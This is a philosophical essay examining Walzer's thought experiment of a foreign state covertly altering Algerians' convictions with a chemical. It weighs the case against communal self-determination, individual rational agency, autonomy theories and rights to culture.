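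Leila might not care about internal control if the insiders who have it are her husband and the generals. McMahan says it is worth little when the local regime is tyrannous. Yet he also observes that in modern times people have usually preferred a despot of their own to even the mildest foreign rule. He quotes a character in Graham Greene's novel *The Comedians* who opposes the Haitian dictator François Duvalier but might fight for him if the American Marines landed: "At least he's Haitian." Leila may feel the same way about her generals. The objector shouldn't assume that she doesn't, because that would also be speaking for her without asking.

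### Is an oppressive people harming itself?

Walzer's rule protects a regime from invasion until it starts to massacre, enslave or expel its people. McMahan thinks no right of self-determination could justify that much protection. An individual's right to run their own life mainly covers choices that concern them, and other people's rights limit it. A parent may have the right to punish a child somewhat too harshly without the neighbours intervening, but past a certain point the neighbours may intervene.

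McMahan says we take the fiction of a collective self too literally if we claim that Algeria is only doing something to itself when it oppresses its women. When a government wrongs some of its citizens, some people are wronging others, and a right the two groups supposedly share can't protect what one does to the other.

McMahan grants that armies should usually stay out of cases of ordinary oppression, because a war would do more harm than it prevented. This matters greatly for the chemical case, where Walzer has removed the harm of war. If bloodshed were the only thing wrong with stopping ordinary oppression, a bloodless remedy might be fine, so McMahan's argument could look like a defence of Sweden.

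Ending the subordination of women is a weak defence of using the chemical. Even if the Algerian people have no right to subordinate women, so that Sweden doesn't violate their self-determination merely by stopping it, the chemical would also replace everything else in their political and religious culture, including many things they had every right to keep. Samir's attachment to Friday prayers, for example, wrongs nobody. Neighbours may step in to stop a child being beaten, but that doesn't entitle them to choose the family's religion, and certainly not the child's.

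Another part of McMahan's argument for a more permissive rule concerns divided countries. Self-government is important for a group only if the group has a certain unity. Left-handed people don't need self-determination, and neither do *Star Trek* enthusiasts, even if the programme means a great deal to them. The members of a group must have something significant in common, such as a culture or political ideals, and they must want a shared life. Some states contain two communities that are each unified in this way but have little unity with each other.

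McMahan imagines a territory where two communities, the Alphas and the Betas, live intermingled and are fighting for control of all of it. The Alphas want to assimilate the Betas or make them second-class citizens. The Betas are willing to respect and even promote the Alphas' culture. He argues that the combined population has the weakest claim to self-determination, because so little unites it. If it matters that both communities govern themselves as far as possible, outsiders could defend helping the Betas, since only a Beta victory would leave room for both.

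Walzer would resist dividing a people up like this. According to the symposium *Introduction*, he treats groups that share a political space as a single collective that has to cope with its deep differences, and he expects its members to give some weight to how their fellow citizens understand their society. McMahan concedes that the Alphas and Betas form a thin political unit, because they will have to live under the same institutions after the war. He thinks there may be a presumption that they should settle those institutions themselves, and that it matters somewhat if the Alphas are the majority. But he doubts that such a thin unity can support a strong rule against intervention.

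Algerian women and men share a language, a religion and their homes, and most of them presumably want to go on living together, so they are not much like the Alphas and Betas. The comparison would fit better if Algeria's secular democrats and religious conservatives had become two hostile peoples. Even then, the comparison would give Sweden no reason to use the chemical. Outsiders may help the Betas because the Betas would let the Alphas remain Alphas. The chemical would leave no conservatives to tolerate, and the secular democrats would lose their own Algerian politics too.

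### Beitz's partial concession

Beitz returned to the dispute in 2009 and agreed with Walzer that none of the critics "had thought enough about the meaning of self-determination" and why we should care about it. He now accepted that even an objectionable political culture can matter morally, because its members identify with it. As the *Introduction* quotes him, interference can threaten the stability of people's sense of membership and disrupt "the pursuit of ends in which individuals have invested themselves".

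This helps with the problem of who speaks for Algeria, because Beitz's reason applies to each person separately. Leila may identify with her religion and hate the family law that the regime bases on it. Both her attachment and the harm the law does her count, and nobody has to decide which of the two represents the authentic Algeria.

Beitz still disagrees with Walzer about how much these attachments matter. He thinks Walzer gives more weight to cultural identity, while Walzer's critics care more about the overall effect on people's well-being. In his view, this makes Walzer too strict about humanitarian intervention. He also still thinks the justification for intervention depends on human rights, which do not vary with local political morality.

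Beitz concedes a reason for restraint that is hard to apply to the chemical. He worries about interference that leaves people unsure where they belong, or unable to pursue what they have given their lives to. An invasion often does both. The chemical leaves everyone secure in their membership of a new Algeria, with new aims they can successfully pursue. If their well-being depends only on how their lives go from then on, Beitz's reason hardly applies. It still applies if Samir keeps a stake in what he was trying to pass on to his children even after he stops wanting to pass it on. Beitz's remark about ends in which people have invested themselves might support that view, but he was writing about ordinary intervention, after which people still have their old ends.

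Beitz also finds Walzer's notion of "fit" ambiguous. At one point it is something foreigners must presume, at another the test of whether a government is legitimate, and later a fact that can hold even when a state is "objectively illegitimate". Leila's exclusion counts against the fit if a government fits when it represents the political life of its people. But if habit and religion are enough to make a government fit, her exclusion may be part of the fit, because she has grown used to it.

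### What if outsiders knew that most Algerians reject the regime?

Much of Walzer's reply depends on what foreigners can't know. So suppose Sweden learns from an honest secret ballot that seven in ten Algerians want the regime gone. Walzer doesn't settle this case, though some of what he says bears on it.

Walzer defends the Algerians' right to a repressive state by saying that it is "the only kind of state that they are likely to call their own", but the ballot shows that most of them don't call it their own. It would also be hard to deny that the lack of fit between government and community is now "radically apparent", which is his test for disregarding a government. The regime's claim to be left alone therefore looks very weak.

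Walzer can still reply that people who reject a government may also reject a rescue. In principle, he lets revolutionaries invite a foreign army if they have the "active and visible support" of a clear majority, but a secret majority doesn't meet that condition. He also believes that rebels with that much support no longer need a foreign army, as long as nobody helps the government.

That last claim is doubtful. Wasserstrom thought it unrealistic to suppose that a modern state needs its citizens' genuine consent to control them, and seven in ten people can be unarmed, watched and afraid of each other. There is an old argument for helping them if they do manage to ask. Beitz notes that the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel thought a state might be justified in intervening at the request of an oppressed people, because the request would show that the unity protecting their state from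 interference had already dissolved.

So the ballot may well justify helping the Algerians to remove their government, but it gives much less support for using the chemical. The seven in ten agree about what they don't want, but they may differ about what they do want. Some may want elections under religious law, others the secular republic that the revolutionaries first promised, and Leila may want her inheritance and her mosque. The chemical would make them all want the same thing, which none of them had proposed.

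We could change the ballot so that the seven in ten want exactly what the Swedes have. They would then be social democrats already, so they would hardly need the chemical. They would need the police to stop arresting them. The chemical would change the convictions of the other three in ten the most. A majority may outvote them and repeal the laws they like, but winning a vote doesn't entitle anyone to remove the losers' convictions, or to have a foreign government do it.

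Sweden might instead be able to jam the secret police's telephones for a month, so that the Algerians could hold their meetings, throw out the generals and start arguing about the family law. Leila might lose some of those arguments, but the chemical in the water would prevent her from having them at all. It would remove her own case for reform, and whatever support she had found for it in her religion, on the same day it ended the dictatorship.

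## Is the wrong done to each person as a reasoner?

Leila could object, without mentioning Algeria, that the Swedes had changed her mind for her when she lost her case for reform. Samir could say the same about his attachment to Friday closing, even if he and his sister want quite different things from their government.

An individualist can turn this complaint into a reply to Walzer:

1. The chemical replaces each Algerian's religious and political convictions without their consent and without offering them any reasons.
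2. Anyone who does this to a person wrongs that person, whatever community they belong to and however good the new convictions are.
3. This wrong is serious enough to explain, on its own, why Sweden should not use the chemical.
4. A case supports a principle only if we would struggle to explain our verdict on the case without it.
5. So the chemical case gives us no reason to think that communal integrity matters.

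Communal integrity may still matter, and Walzer may have better evidence for it, such as the case of Nicaragua. But he meant the chemical case to isolate communal integrity, and the individualist thinks he failed because replacing the army with a drug added something that most invasions lack. Similarly, we would learn little about whether noise tires factory workers by studying a noisy machine that also leaked carbon monoxide.

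No author is obviously associated with this reply. Walzer's critics were arguing with him about military intervention, so they had little reason to dwell on the drug. The closest published view is about consent. As the philosopher Renzo explains in *Revolution and Intervention*, Fernando Tesón and James Pattison have argued that outsiders may rescue people from ordinary oppression only if the intended beneficiaries consent, and they mean the individual victims, not the political community. Sweden could hardly have that consent if it put the drug in the water supply.

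Renzo objects that this leaves out self-determination, because a people's will is more than the sum of its members' wills and so can't be found by adding up individual consents. The objection is fair for an army, which liberates or occupies a whole country at once, so somebody has to decide for everyone. It is weaker here, because Algerians don't have to decide Samir's convictions collectively.

Renzo's own account of self-determination may even support the individualist. He thinks a community is self-determining when its members can regard what the group does as a genuine expression of how they have combined their personal agency, for example by voting or arguing in public. If he is right, Sweden would damage Algeria's self-determination *by* overriding the agency of each Algerian. The community might also have a complaint, but it would depend on the complaints of individual Algerians.

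Walzer also cannot easily dismiss the reply as foreign to his thinking. In a footnote he adopts Nozick's view that rights are constraints on what we may do, which Nozick defends on Kantian grounds. The individualist only adds that one of these constraints protects a person's mind.

### One Algerian, living alone

We can test the reply by imagining someone who has no community. Yusuf is an Algerian engineer who looks after a weather station on an island in the South Atlantic. He has no family left, hasn't spoken to another Algerian for years and will never go back. He prays alone, and he believes that countries should live under religious law. One evening a visiting Swedish doctor puts a dose of the chemical in Yusuf's coffee. The next morning Yusuf is a social democrat and has no sense of loss.

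The doctor has done something terrible to Yusuf. Yet Algeria is unchanged, nobody there has lost a partner in the common life, and Yusuf had no part in that life left to lose. If the doctor wrongs him as gravely as Sweden would wrong any one Algerian through the water supply, we can explain the wrong Sweden would do to each Algerian without appealing to the community.

Walzer could answer that Yusuf still belongs to a historic community because he still holds its religion. So suppose Yusuf gave up his childhood religion long ago and worked out his own creed from the stars and a few old books, one that nobody else shares or ever will. Drugging him to make him give it up seems just as wrong.

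The test gives us good reason to think that dosing a person is gravely wrong even without a community, but it doesn't rule out that a community adds to the wrong where there is one. To find out, we would need cases in which nobody bypasses anyone's reason.

Suppose that some of Leila's friends, instead of foreigners, invent the chemical and put it in the water in Algiers. On the rational agency account, they wrong their neighbours just as Sweden would. Walzer's argument applies less easily to them, because it concerns what *outsiders* may determine. He distinguishes politics from "mere coercion and bureaucratic manipulation", so he could reply that people who drug their fellow citizens have stopped doing politics with them. But he would then be objecting to the drugging itself, which is most of what the individualist wanted him to admit.

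This version also shows why the most permissive view of intervention doesn't help Sweden. Renzo reports that several prominent philosophers, including McMahan, now think outsiders may intervene whether or not the beneficiaries welcome it, provided the war meets the usual conditions, such as proportionality. In his later work, Tesón defends this view by arguing that whatever justifies a revolution also justifies an intervention. Leila may well have a right to rise against the generals, but she has no right to drug her brother, so she can't pass such a right on to the Swedes.

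### Why it is wrong to bypass someone's reason

McMahan separates coercion from compulsion with the example of a parent who wants her child to stay in his room. She coerces him if she threatens to spank him for leaving, and she compels him if she locks him in. The chemical differs from both because it would leave the door open and make the child love the room. A child behind a locked door still wants to go out and can resent his mother for stopping him. The chemical would remove both the wish and the resentment, which makes it seem gentler than a threat even though it interferes with more of him.

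Immanuel Kant gives the classic explanation of why this is wrong. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he holds that we must never treat the humanity in a person merely as a means, but always also as an end, and he connects that humanity with the power to set one's own ends. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The trick works only while the lender doesn't know about it, so the lender can't possibly agree to what the borrower is doing, just as Samir can't agree to a secret dose.

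The Swedes could protest that they want only what is good for the Algerians, and so aren't using them. But Kant says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that I can benefit other people only according to their idea of happiness, not by forcing mine on them, though he makes an exception for young children and the insane. He also denies that I can have a duty to perfect another person, because he thinks a person's perfection consists in setting their own ends by their own understanding of duty. On this view, the Swedes would be attempting something that only Samir can do.

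Not every philosophical account of manipulation gives grounds for condemning the Swedes. Robert Noggle once analysed manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator accepts. That definition fits con men. But sincere Swedes think they are bringing Algerian minds *up* to standard, so by this definition they may not be manipulators. Someone who wants to condemn them for manipulation has to look at how the influence works, whatever the Swedes believe.

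Because the chemical supplies knowledge as well as will, Samir can give good reasons for social democracy after drinking it. But those reasons don't explain why he changed sides. If the Swedes had designed the chemical to instil some other ideology, he would have woken up with equally fluent reasons for that one. When a neighbour argues with him, a bad argument is more likely to fail than a good one, and Samir can always say he isn't convinced. The chemical works equally well whether the case for social democracy is strong or weak, and he never gets a chance to reject its conclusion.

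This also explains why an individualist would let missionaries preach to anyone willing to listen. As *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* recounts, the eighteenth-century jurist Christian Wolff argued that states should not seek to influence one another's religions or force one another to accept missionaries. An individualist would object only to the force.

### A right to mental integrity

Perhaps Sweden wrongs the Algerians simply by interfering with their bodies. Secretly drugging someone is already an offence in most places, so we may not need to appeal to reasoning to explain the wrong.

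That can't be the whole explanation. Many governments add fluoride to drinking water to protect people's teeth, and they don't ask each resident first. Some people object to this as mass medication, but few of them would think it comparable to erasing everyone's religion. Now suppose that instead of using a drug, the Swedes broadcast a tone that has the same effect on anyone who hears it. They put nothing into anyone's body, but what they do seems about as bad as before. So the worst part of the wrong must be what happens to the mind.

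The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014) that legal systems protect bodies and brains systematically but minds only piecemeal. They propose a human right to mental self-determination and a new criminal offence covering severe interventions in other people's minds. Other writers call a similar right the right to mental integrity.

Bublitz and Merkel distinguish direct interventions, such as drugs and electrical stimulation, which act on the brain itself, from indirect ones, which people perceive through their senses and then have to process in their own minds. They are much more suspicious of direct interventions, because people generally have some control over what they make of a speech but none over what a drug does to their neurons.

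The philosopher Neil Levy is sceptical of this kind of distinction, arguing that changing someone's mind by acting directly on the brain isn't in itself worse than changing it through the environment. He thinks we should weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each method. The broadcast tone suggests that he is partly right, because it enters through the ears like a speech, but its victims have no more control over it than over a drug. The direct route is therefore a warning sign. It matters more whether people can consider the influence and accept or reject it before it changes them, and neither the chemical nor the tone lets them do that.

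Other people's rights might still limit a right over one's own mind, just as McMahan thinks they limit the right to run one's own life. Samir's convictions are not entirely his own business if they help keep his sister under her husband's authority, so a defender of Sweden could say he has forfeited his protection.

Human rights law deals with this problem by separating convictions from conduct. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a state may limit how people manifest their religion to protect others, but it may not limit their freedom to hold one. An Algerian court could therefore stop Samir from taking more than his share of an inheritance, and fine him if he tried. The separation is imperfect because convictions do lead to conduct, but as long as the police or a judge could prevent the conduct, it is hard to see why anyone would need to remove the conviction.

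### Nobody feels any loss

The most awkward detail for the individualist is that the Algerians don't mind the change afterwards. A brainwashing victim in a film ordinarily struggles against thoughts that don't feel like his own, but Samir opens the shop on Friday without any such struggle and is pleased to see women standing for election. If these are now his values, it isn't obvious what the Swedes have taken from him.

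Whether they *are* his depends on what makes a value someone's own, and theories of autonomy differ on this. In structural theories, the answer depends on how a person's attitudes fit together now, while in historical theories it also depends on how the person came to have them.

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known structural theory in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He observes that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it, and above all he wants to act on that second desire. When he gives in, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. In later work Frankfurt puts more weight on wholeheartedness, which roughly means being satisfied with the desires one acts on and having no settled wish to change them.

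After the chemical, Samir easily passes this test. He wants women to inherit equally, is glad that he wants it, and feels no conflict about it. Frankfurt accepts that if manipulators give someone an entirely new character and the person identifies with it, he is responsible for what he goes on to do, regardless of how he acquired that character.

So on a structural theory, nothing is wrong with Samir's new values. The theory would support an objection if the Swedes' drug took a month to work and changed his desires before anything else. For a few weeks, Samir would want things he despises, much like the unwilling addict. The conflict would end once the drug took full effect. It seems odd that Sweden could escape the objection by making a drug that doesn't cause this temporary conflict.

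A case in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) closely resembles that of the Algerians. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he has a team of brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values as Ann and remove the ones that compete with them. Beth now works as Ann does, and when she reflects on her new life, she approves of it wholeheartedly.

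Frankfurt would have to say that the two women are equally autonomous. Mele thinks they are not, and that the difference must lie in their histories, since they now have the same values in the same order. On his view, a person does not autonomously hold a value if other people installed it by bypassing her capacities for controlling her mental life, she did not arrange for this, and she can't in practice get rid of it.

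The first two conditions fit Samir exactly. The third is less certain, because Walzer doesn't say how firmly the chemical fixes the new values. If Samir could return to his old views over a few years of reading and argument, Mele would have less reason to deny that the new values were Samir's own in the meantime. If the effect is permanent, the dosing is clearly wrong on Mele's theory.

John Christman has defended two historical tests, and they may give different results here. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asks whether the person resisted the process that produced a desire, or would have resisted it if they had paid attention to it. Samir would have poured the water down the sink if he had known what was in it, so his new values fail. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from a trait if they reflected on how they came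 to have it. After the chemical, Samir is a social democrat who cares about civil liberties. He may be furious when he learns what the Swedes did and still not feel alienated from the values they gave him. Christman also requires that nothing has distorted the person's reflection, and one could argue that the chemical has. But Samir's new values fail the later test only if that argument works, because he would be judging them with the values the Swedes gave him.

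The case against Sweden should not depend on which theory is correct, though. Frankfurt, Mele and Christman mainly ask whether the person who results from a process governs himself, while the individualist objects to what someone did to the person who was there before. Suppose an employer forges a clerk's signature on a request for a transfer to Oslo, and the clerk comes to love Oslo. His life there may be entirely his own, but the employer still had no right to sign for him. (Whether his later approval could excuse the forgery is a separate question.) Similarly, someone could accept Frankfurt's whole theory, agree that Samir's new values are really his, and still hold that the Swedes wronged him by deciding what his values would be.

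The individualist still has to explain why the wrong is so grave, since a forged signature is usually a minor matter. Mele's case suggests an explanation. Beth had spent years working out what to care about, and the dean destroyed the result along with her chance to defend it. But on this explanation, the wrong is worse for reflective people than for those who never examined the views they absorbed. An individualist who wants to protect everyone equally should say that each person has authority over their own mind, even if they have made little use of it.

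### The objection from upbringing

Samir got his religion from his upbringing, not from reasoning. His parents took him to the mosque when he was four, praised him when he sat still, and told him stories about people who prayed and people who didn't. Swedish children become social democrats in much the same way. If instilling values without giving reasons wrongs a person, it seems that nearly every parent has wronged their children. If it doesn't, the individualist needs a different objection to what the Swedes did, because they would then have done to the Algerians only what an upbringing does, but overnight.

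One reply is that a small child doesn't yet have the judgment that the Swedes bypass, and needs some values to start with in order to learn to judge. Kant's exception for young children fits this well. It explains why we expect more argument and less training as a child grows up, and why a father who still decides what his thirty-year-old daughter believes is doing something wrong.

But suppose the chemical worked only on newborn babies, so that every Algerian child born from now on would grow up a social democrat whatever their parents taught them. The babies cannot yet reason, so the chemical would not bypass their reasoning, and the adults would keep all their convictions. If that settled the matter, Sweden would not be wronging anyone as a reasoner. The individualist could borrow Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future, which adults must hold in trust until the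 children can use it. This helps if the chemical would prevent the children from ever thinking differently, but much less if they could reconsider at eighteen, like other people. Many readers will still think that Sweden has done something dreadful to Algeria, and Walzer can explain why more easily than his critics can.

The idea of an open future suggests a second reply, that a decent upbringing leaves people able to revise what they learned. Leila's teachers, for example, can't have expected her to use the scriptures they taught her against the family law. The reply plausibly implies that some upbringings do wrong children, such as those in sects that teach their members to treat every doubt as a sin. But it is a weak defence of the individualist position. Walzer never says that the Algerians lose the ability to change their minds again. If the Swedes can make a chemical whose effects are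 as open to revision as those of an ordinary childhood, the reply gives no reason to distinguish the two, yet dosing Samir with the chemical still seems plainly wrong.

The clearest difference between the chemical and parents' influence is that the chemical destroys commitments people already have. A four-year-old has no religion for parents to replace, but Samir is a grown man who has arranged his working week, his friendships and his children's education around what he believes. Parents also have no neutral option. A child whose parents refused to pass on any values would still pick some up from the street or the television, and someone has to take responsibility for the early choices. The Swedes can instead leave Samir with the values he has and, if they like, argue with him about them.

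This last reply seems the strongest, and the point about undeveloped capacities supports it. Together they explain why someone may shape a child's values without having the same licence to shape an adult's.

The objector can also point to how Samir was influenced as an adult. The regime censors the newspapers, the preachers work for the state, and people who break certain customs get hurt. A historical theory of autonomy may therefore find fault with his old values too. If he would have resisted this treatment had he understood it, then by Christman's first test some of his convictions were never fully his own, and the Swedes could claim they were only removing what the regime had put there.

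Some of this is true, and it should make individualists as critical of the Algerian regime as they are of Sweden. But the damage the regime has already done to people's judgment doesn't entitle Sweden to override what is left of it. If the regime has damaged Samir's ability to judge for himself, a friend would try to repair that ability, for instance by smuggling in newspapers, and leave the judging to him. The chemical would replace one set of unexamined convictions with another.

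### A chemical that only improves reasoning

Perhaps Sweden could repair the ability chemically. Suppose a new version of the drink instills no political views, but makes people better at spotting fallacies, remembering evidence, and noticing when fear or flattery has influenced them. Over the following year, many Algerians change their views about the generals, some change their views about religion, and others don't change their views.

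The individualist complaint applies only in part here. The Swedes have still altered everyone's mind without consent, so Bublitz and Merkel would have reason to object. But the Swedes bypassed Samir's judgment only when they decided to improve it, and nobody has bypassed his reason to give him new values. If he changes his mind about Friday closing, he does so because he has thought about it, and he is now less likely to be persuaded by a bad argument for opening the shop.

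That seems a lesser wrong than the original, and the practice of iodizing salt suggests that it may sometimes be no wrong at all. Iodine deficiency in pregnancy and early childhood can impair mental development, so many countries require producers to add iodine to salt. Whole populations think better as a result, and few people feel that their governments have violated their minds, though nobody asked them individually. The comparison is imperfect, because the iodine prevents a deficiency, the policy is public, and a country's own government usually adopts it. If the Swedes announced the new chemical, put it in bottles instead of the water supply, and let people choose whether to take it, an individualist would have little reason left to object.

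Whether the chemical wrongs each person as a reasoner depends largely on what counts as better reasoning. Samir treats scripture as evidence about how to live. If the chemical makes him trust it less, the Swedes have taken a side in that argument and called it an improvement in logic. A neutral version would leave him with his starting points and make him better at working out what follows from them. Leila would probably find better arguments for her inheritance, and Samir might find better ones for closing the shop on Fridays. So if every Algerian became a social democrat within a week of drinking the chemical, that would be a reason to suspect it wasn't neutral.

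## Is there a wrong to the community that individual wrongs do not explain?

Walzer's defenders can agree that Sweden wrongs each Algerian as a reasoner and claim that it also wrongs the community. We can test this claim by comparing cases in which the same thing happens to each person but different things happen to the community, and then by considering a case in which outsiders bypass nobody's reason.

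### A thousand towns or one village

Suppose a government has a thousand doses of a chemical that replaces someone's religion and first language with those of the country's majority. Like the Swedish version, it leaves no sense of loss. The government could give the doses to a thousand people, each in a different town, who share a minority religion and language with several million others. Or it could give them to the thousand inhabitants of one village, who are the only people in the world with their religion and language.

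The chemical does the same thing to every victim's mind, so if the individualist has described the whole wrong, dosing the village and dosing scattered people should be equally bad. Many people will think it worse to dose the village, because that leaves nobody who can read the inscription over the shrine door, while the scattered dosing leaves millions who still say the old prayers.

Some of this reaction has nothing to do with the community, though. A ministry that picks out the village seems to despise the villagers, and contempt makes many acts worse. We can remove the contempt by supposing that the ministry draws names by lottery and that, by coincidence, every name comes from the village. The scattered victims also have a better chance of recovering what they lost, because their husbands and wives remember how they used to pray and can argue with them about it. An individualist can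 count this as a difference in what the ministry does to each person. We can remove that difference by supposing that the change is permanent for everyone. Grief, on the other hand, makes the scattered case worse, because the victims leave behind a thousand families of bewildered relatives, while the villagers all change together and don't miss who the others used to be.

These corrections narrow the gap between the two cases, and some readers may think they close it. The gap is easier to see if we consider someone the ministry missed. Suppose Anka, one of the villagers, is away on a fishing boat when the ministry doses the other 999. She comes home and greets her mother, who doesn't understand her. Nobody has altered Anka's mind, and she can still pray, but she can't perform the main rite, which needs seven voices, and she has no one left to speak her language with.

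An individualist can accept that Anka has a complaint but deny that it is a new kind. Her complaint may depend on the wrong done to her neighbours, just as a widow's grievance against her husband's murderer depends on the wrong done to him. If her neighbours had all converted after a year of honest conversations with missionaries, Anka would be just as lonely, but it isn't obvious that anyone would have wronged her. To test whether there is a separate wrong to the community, we need a case where outsiders deliberately end a way of life without wronging anyone as a reasoner.

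### Buying out a way of life

This time the ministry uses money instead of a chemical. It wants the village's language and religion to disappear because it finds the separate schools a nuisance, so it offers an annual grant to any family that brings up its children in the majority's language and religion. The ministry is open about its aim. The villagers aren't poor, nobody punishes a family that refuses, and a family that accepts can later change its mind. Over forty years, one family after another takes the grant, and eventually the last person who knows the rites dies.

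The villagers may all have taken the grant without preferring the money to their old way of life. Suppose there are 100 families, and each one that keeps up the old ways adds 0.1 units of benefit to every family in the village, including those that have taken the grant, since they still come to the festivals. The grant is worth 4 units. A family that accepts it gains 4 and loses the 0.1 it was providing for itself, so it comes out 3.9 ahead whatever the others do. But each family has 100 × 0.1 = 10 units if they all refuse, and only 4 if they all accept. Every family can therefore weigh its reasons correctly and still end up with something worse by its own standards.

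Economists call this a collective action problem. On the rational agency account, the villagers have no complaint about it, because the ministry gave each family a genuine reason and let it decide. No single family can easily object to its own offer either. Any complaint would be about the scheme as a whole, which used a hundred separate decisions to settle a matter that the villagers could have settled together. Such a complaint fits Raz's conditions for a jointly held right, because the good is public to the group and no single family's interest in it would be enough to oblige the ministry not to make offers.

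Suppose instead that the ministry makes one offer to the whole village, and after months of debate everyone votes to accept it. The language will still disappear. Many of us would find that sad, but the ministry would not have taken the decision away from the villagers. So the objection to the original scheme seems to be mainly about who decided.

A stronger claim would be that people have a right to their culture's survival. *Cultural Success* considers a view of this kind, starting from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's observation that attachment to a project generally involves wanting it to flourish. If people have rights that protect their cultural attachments, it seems natural that those rights should promote the culture's success, and perhaps even that its success should be the measure of whether people fully enjoy them. But suppose a shoe factory opens in the next valley, young villagers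 move there for the wages, and the language dies out within the same forty years. This would violate a right to success, although nobody was trying to change the village. Such a right would also give the villagers a grievance if their own children merely lost interest. A right to decide together demands less, because it lets the villagers give up their language and only forbids the ministry to arrange that for them.

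The ministry's grants work by getting families to decide separately, so they would stop working if the villagers made a binding agreement to refuse. The boycotts that Walzer seems to allow may look harsher than a grant, but a boycotted country can still decide as a country how to respond.

An individualist might try to cover this case with another individual right. If someone paid each of your friends to drop you, you would have a complaint even though nobody had bypassed anyone's reason, and Anka could say that the grants did much the same to her. This reply seems fair, but the right it adds goes beyond the rational agency account. That right protects people's interest in sharing a life with others, which is close to what the membership account protects.

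### What do the villagers lose?

The philosopher Charles Taylor would start by asking what kind of good a shared language is. *Irreducibly Social Goods as a Presupposition for the Defense of Collective Right* sets out his distinction between *convergent* goods, which break down into goods for individuals, and *irreducibly social* goods, which depend on a shared background of meaning and do not break down this way. A flood wall is a convergent good because, although it protects the whole village at once, we can describe what it does for each house. A joke in the village's language is different because it exists only if several people share the understanding that makes it funny.

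Taylor's distinction explains why we can't measure the village's loss by adding up a thousand private losses, but it doesn't settle who has the complaint. A conversation also needs more than one person, but it is good for the people having it, and we don't think of the pair as a third party with interests of its own. So Taylor's idea is compatible with both the group account and the membership account, and a defender of the group account needs a further premise to show that a social good gives the community itself claims.

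The distinction also doesn't explain what is wrong with exchanging one culture for another. The dosed villagers share a new language with its own jokes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiculturalism, Taylor thinks we should presume that diverse cultures have equal worth. If they do, the ministry has replaced one set of irreducibly social goods with another that is just as valuable.

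Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, connect communities more directly to the lives of their members. They discuss *encompassing groups*, whose cultures cover many important parts of life and shape the people who grow up in them. Such a group is too big for everyone to know everyone, but its members recognise one another as members, and belonging is a large part of how they understand themselves. They belong because of who they are, without having to achieve anything. The culture gives them most of their goals and a secure sense of identity that doesn't depend on success. When the culture decays or other people despise it, its members have fewer and less attractive options, and their self-respect suffers.

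Margalit and Raz call self-determination a group right, but their justification for it belongs with the membership account. They hold that a group's interests matter morally only because of their value to individuals, which is why, other things being equal, the fortunes of a larger group matter more. Their view resembles the group account in holding that a group's interests can't be reduced to its members' interests. For instance, an American moon landing may raise the world's opinion of the United States without benefiting any Americans.

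Their argument has the awkward implication that the chemical spares the villagers the usual harm of losing a culture. Margalit and Raz say that people can shed one culture and acquire another, but that the process is slow and painful and rarely succeeds completely. The chemical makes it quick, painless and complete, and the villagers wake up with a secure place in a flourishing culture, perhaps with better prospects than before. Margalit and Raz could reply that self-determination is a right to decide, which holds even when the group decides badly. That is a good reply to a ministry that merely thinks it knows best. But they justify the right by saying that members are best placed to judge what their group needs, so the reply is weaker if we stipulate, as Walzer does for Sweden, that the outsiders have found something better.

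The same difficulty arises for Will Kymlicka, who developed the best-known liberal defence of minority rights. He values a culture as a *context of choice*. To choose how to live, people need options, and a culture both supplies the options and gives them their meaning. *The autonomy argument for liberal nationalism* (Patten 1999) describes the wider argument that people need a rich and healthy national culture to choose autonomously. Kymlicka's theory also belongs with the membership account, although it is close to the rational agency account because it values culture for what it does for people who think about how to live. It explains well why it is wrong to destroy a culture and leave its members without another, but it is less able to explain what is wrong with the ministry's chemical, which supplies a new context of choice, possibly with more careers in it.

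Theories based on what people need from a culture therefore do not easily explain why it would be wrong to replace that culture with a good substitute. *Against Democratic Interventionism* (2015), Anna Stilz's reply to the philosopher Michael Blake, defends a theory that handles this case better because it is based on what people have made. Blake thinks that democracy is a basic moral right and that liberal states may in principle use coercion to spread it. In practice he would rarely allow this, for eight prudential reasons, including that citizens may rally round the regime and that foreigners often misunderstand the society they want to improve. He rules out such coercion in principle only against other liberal democracies. Sweden and the United States, for example, disagree about how to regulate markets fairly, but neither may force its view on the other. The people of each country share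 a project of working out what it means to treat citizens as equals, and in Blake's words, "respecting these people involves respecting that which they have made together".

Stilz accepts this reason but asks why it should apply only to liberal democracies. People in other societies can also work out a shared conception of justice, as long as the society makes a good-faith effort to respect all its citizens and include them in its political reasoning. If all citizens, including minorities, willingly take part in this project and can reasonably value it, she thinks outsiders have a principled reason to tolerate it.

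Suppose Anka's village has an assembly like this. The chemical can't make the villagers the authors of their new institutions, even if those institutions are better. Authorship also explains the grants case, because the ministry got rid of the village's institutions without letting the villagers decide the matter as a body. The claim belongs to the members because they made something together. The theory explains the language less well. People write an assembly's rules and decide how to run a festival, but nobody deliberately wrote the grammar, and most speakers have never thought of it as a project.

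Stilz's condition also excludes Walzer's Algeria, since Leila can hardly be a willing participant in a project that gives her so little say. Blake, in *Political Liberalism Abroad*, objects that principled respect for an illiberal government means respecting some people's supposed right to repress others. Walzer is open to this objection, though Stilz can largely avoid it. A defender of Walzer could still say that the chemical would give Leila no part in shaping Algeria's institutions, since the Swedes would shape them without her, just as the generals had excluded her.

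### Does anyone need a culture of their own?

Jeremy Waldron doubts that people need a community like Anka's. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, he takes his picture of the modern self from the novelist Salman Rushdie. Someone can live in San Francisco, eat Chinese food, listen to Italian opera and practise Buddhist meditation without belonging to any one culture, and still have plenty of meaningful options. Waldron also thinks communities are less cosy in the real world than in books. They aren't neatly separated from one another, and an old hatred of the neighbours may hold their members together as much as an old tradition does.

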